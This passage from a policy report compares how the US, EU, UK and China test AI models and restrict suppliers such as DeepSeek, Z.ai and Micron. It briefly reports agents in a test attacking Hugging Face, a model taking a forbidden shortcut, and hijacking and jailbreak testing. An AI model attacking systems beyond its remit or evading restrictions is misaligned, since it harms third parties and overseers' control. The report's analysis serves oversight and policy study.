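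The European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can examine a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission more legal power over a model's behaviour than CAISI has.

The threshold may miss models that worry security agencies. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights active for each token, times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model R1 is built on. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach, but this isn't automatic.

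European rules on suppliers are separate and, so far, weaker. The EU's 5G toolbox of 2020 recommends that member states restrict high-risk telecoms suppliers, but leaves the decision to them. (The AI Act uses "high-risk" differently, to describe uses of AI such as screening job applicants.) By June 2023, only ten of the 27 member states had imposed such restrictions on suppliers. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would let the EU require the removal of high-risk suppliers from critical sectors. It can't take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

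A European ministry worried about DeepSeek must therefore look mainly to its own government. Regulators can also use data protection law. On 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release, Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order covered the company's handling of data and wouldn't have stopped anyone from running the weights on their own computer.

### The United Kingdom

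Britain's AISI has a narrower remit than CAISI's. In February 2025, the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. AISI doesn't assess bias or freedom of speech, so the Chinese Communist Party's influence on a chatbot's answers is largely outside its work.

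AISI has mostly tested Chinese models for what attackers could do with them. It put Chinese developers six to ten months behind their American rivals in 2025 and found a smaller gap in July 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*. Its tests of GLM-5.2 covered single tasks, such as finding security flaws, and longer attacks. These results help the government prepare for attacks, but they don't show whether a ministry could safely use GLM-5.2 on its own email.

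No British law requires a developer to give AISI a model, and AISI can't block a release. Ministers hold the powers over suppliers. The Procurement Act 2023 lets them put a company on a debarment list if they consider it a threat to national security, and the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets them order network operators to remove a supplier's equipment. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, gives technical advice.

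Britain has combined supplier rules with technical testing before, when the Huawei centre's reports informed ministers' decisions about the company. It has no equivalent centre for any AI developer. AISI could provide similar evidence, but ministers don't have to ask for it before excluding a company.

### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, groups risks into those inherent in the technology, those from how people use it, and wider effects on society. Inherent risks include unreliable outputs and weaknesses in data, while risks from use include crime and cyberattacks. The framework also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might acquire through AI (Geopolitical Monitor).

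This resembles the distinction between model risk and control-and-access risk, but isn't the same. The framework's first edition, from 2024, listed a foreign cutoff of chips, software and tools as an inherent risk. Under the two-way test, that is a control-and-access risk, because cutting off supply doesn't change how a chip works. The Chinese government may see it as a property of the technology, though, because dependence on American chips affects almost every Chinese AI system.

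The framework is guidance, but China also has binding rules. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment first. Under the accompanying technical standard, the company must ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, drawn from a larger bank, and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. Many of the questions concern political content. China therefore requires more testing before release than the United States or Britain, but part of the aim is to protect the Communist Party. The rules don't apply to services offered only abroad. MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt this system to other dangers.

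China handles suppliers through a different procedure. In March 2023 its internet regulator opened a security review of the American chipmaker Micron, and 51 days later it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying the company's products. It said Micron's products had serious security problems but published no technical details. An American company could make the same complaint about this decision that Chinese companies make about U.S. government decisions.

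### The Ministry of State Security's warning

No American model is approved for public use in China, and American developers don't officially serve customers there. Many Chinese programmers use these models anyway through relay services, intermediaries that offer access to many models in one place. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned about the risks of these services, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*.

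Besides the secret substitution of cheaper models, the ministry warned that some operators stored users' data without proper encryption, which meant it might leak or be sold. Some platforms contained backdoors that could steal accounts or spy on programmers' devices. "Backdoor" here means a hidden way into a computer system, not behaviour trained into a model's weights. The ministry told developers to use authorised platforms.

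Almost all of the warning is about the host. A trustworthy relay would remove each problem, even if it passed the same prompts to the same American model. The warning is also not a ban, as the ministry recognised that some operators were legitimate.

MacCarthy reports that by July Chinese authorities had gone further and told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, claiming that security flaws let the United States watch what users did. American officials make nearly the same accusation against DeepSeek. The officials making these claims in both countries also want their own companies to succeed, so the claims deserve equal scrutiny.

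### Cases that fall between the two routes

American supplier rules work poorly for a domestic model that misbehaves. The council could in theory recommend an order against an American developer, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic makes that easier. But that ruling concerned behaviour the company had trained on purpose. If a model finds a forbidden shortcut that nobody wanted, it's doubtful that any person has "manipulated" it.

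The agency using the model then makes the decision. Under the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, civilian agencies must test AI before using it for "high-impact" decisions and stop using it if it doesn't meet the minimum standards. The June memorandum covers military and intelligence agencies, but its clause on ending contracts requires a repeated pattern of conduct by the company, so one serious failure by a model might not be enough. None of these rules would have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own test. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, so they might not have covered an unreleased research model either.

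A foreign model can test well even though its developer is under government restrictions. GLM-5.2 withstood all the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, but its developer, Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The listing restricts what Americans may export to Z.ai but doesn't by itself stop them from using its model. The civilian order names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, according to CyberScoop, so civilian agencies can decide for themselves whether to use GLM-5.2 unless another rule applies. Defence contractors probably can't use it for their government work, because the 2026 defence authorisation act covers developers on certain government lists. Two American officials could therefore lawfully reach opposite decisions based on the same good test result.

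A good test result wouldn't guarantee a model's acceptance elsewhere. EU member states keep responsibility for their own national security, so one of them could exclude a model that fully complies with the AI Act. In Britain, ministers or the department buying the model would decide. In China, an American model would need official approval however well it performed.

Supplier rules and model testing do little to protect a country from attackers who use a model against it. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model (House Homeland Security Committee). South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers more than a year earlier, but that couldn't have prevented the attack. Banks can learn from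 tests what to expect, but protecting them is a job for ordinary cybersecurity agencies.

### Binding force and speed

The table compares the main measures. The speeds come from single cases, so they show what has happened rather than what is typical.

| Measure | What it judges | Legal force | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supply chain order | Supplier and its products | Binding on agencies and many contractors | DeepSeek: civilian order 18 months after R1's release |
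| CAISI and AISI tests | Model | None | Kimi K3: joint results within 15 days of its announcement |
| US pre-release review | Model | Voluntary | 30 days, before release |
| EU AI Act | Model and developer's precautions | Binding, with fines | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU 5G toolbox | Supplier | Recommendation to member states | Ten of 27 states had acted after more than three years |
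| UK telecoms direction | Supplier | Binding on network operators | Huawei: ban announced in July 2020, legal order in October 2022, removal from 5G due by the end of 2027 |
| Chinese security assessment | Model's answers and developer's precautions | Binding on public services in China | Before launch |
| Chinese cybersecurity review | Supplier's products | Binding on critical infrastructure | Micron: 51 days |

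Testing can be quick partly because no one has to act on the results. A supplier order takes longer because officials must gather evidence, hear the company and prepare for a challenge in court. Individual agencies can restrict what runs on their own computers much faster. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek eight days after R1 came out, according to NDTV Profit, so the 18-month wait for a civilian order didn't leave the whole government exposed.

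A supplier order also lasts longer than a test result. The order against DeepSeek covers the company's later models without a new investigation, whereas CAISI has to test each release. This is an advantage if the danger is Chinese law, which stays the same from one version to the next. If the danger is poor resistance to hijacking, the order may keep out a later version even though DeepSeek has fixed the problem. The secretary's annual review could correct this, but the rules don't require a new test.

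To make testing more useful to buyers, Remler's study for CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of the study. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaking and agent hijacking, and CISA would issue alerts. Three days is long enough to try known attacks on a model but too short for a serious search for hidden behaviour. An agency with sensitive work would still have to wait for slower tests or decide how far to trust the developer.
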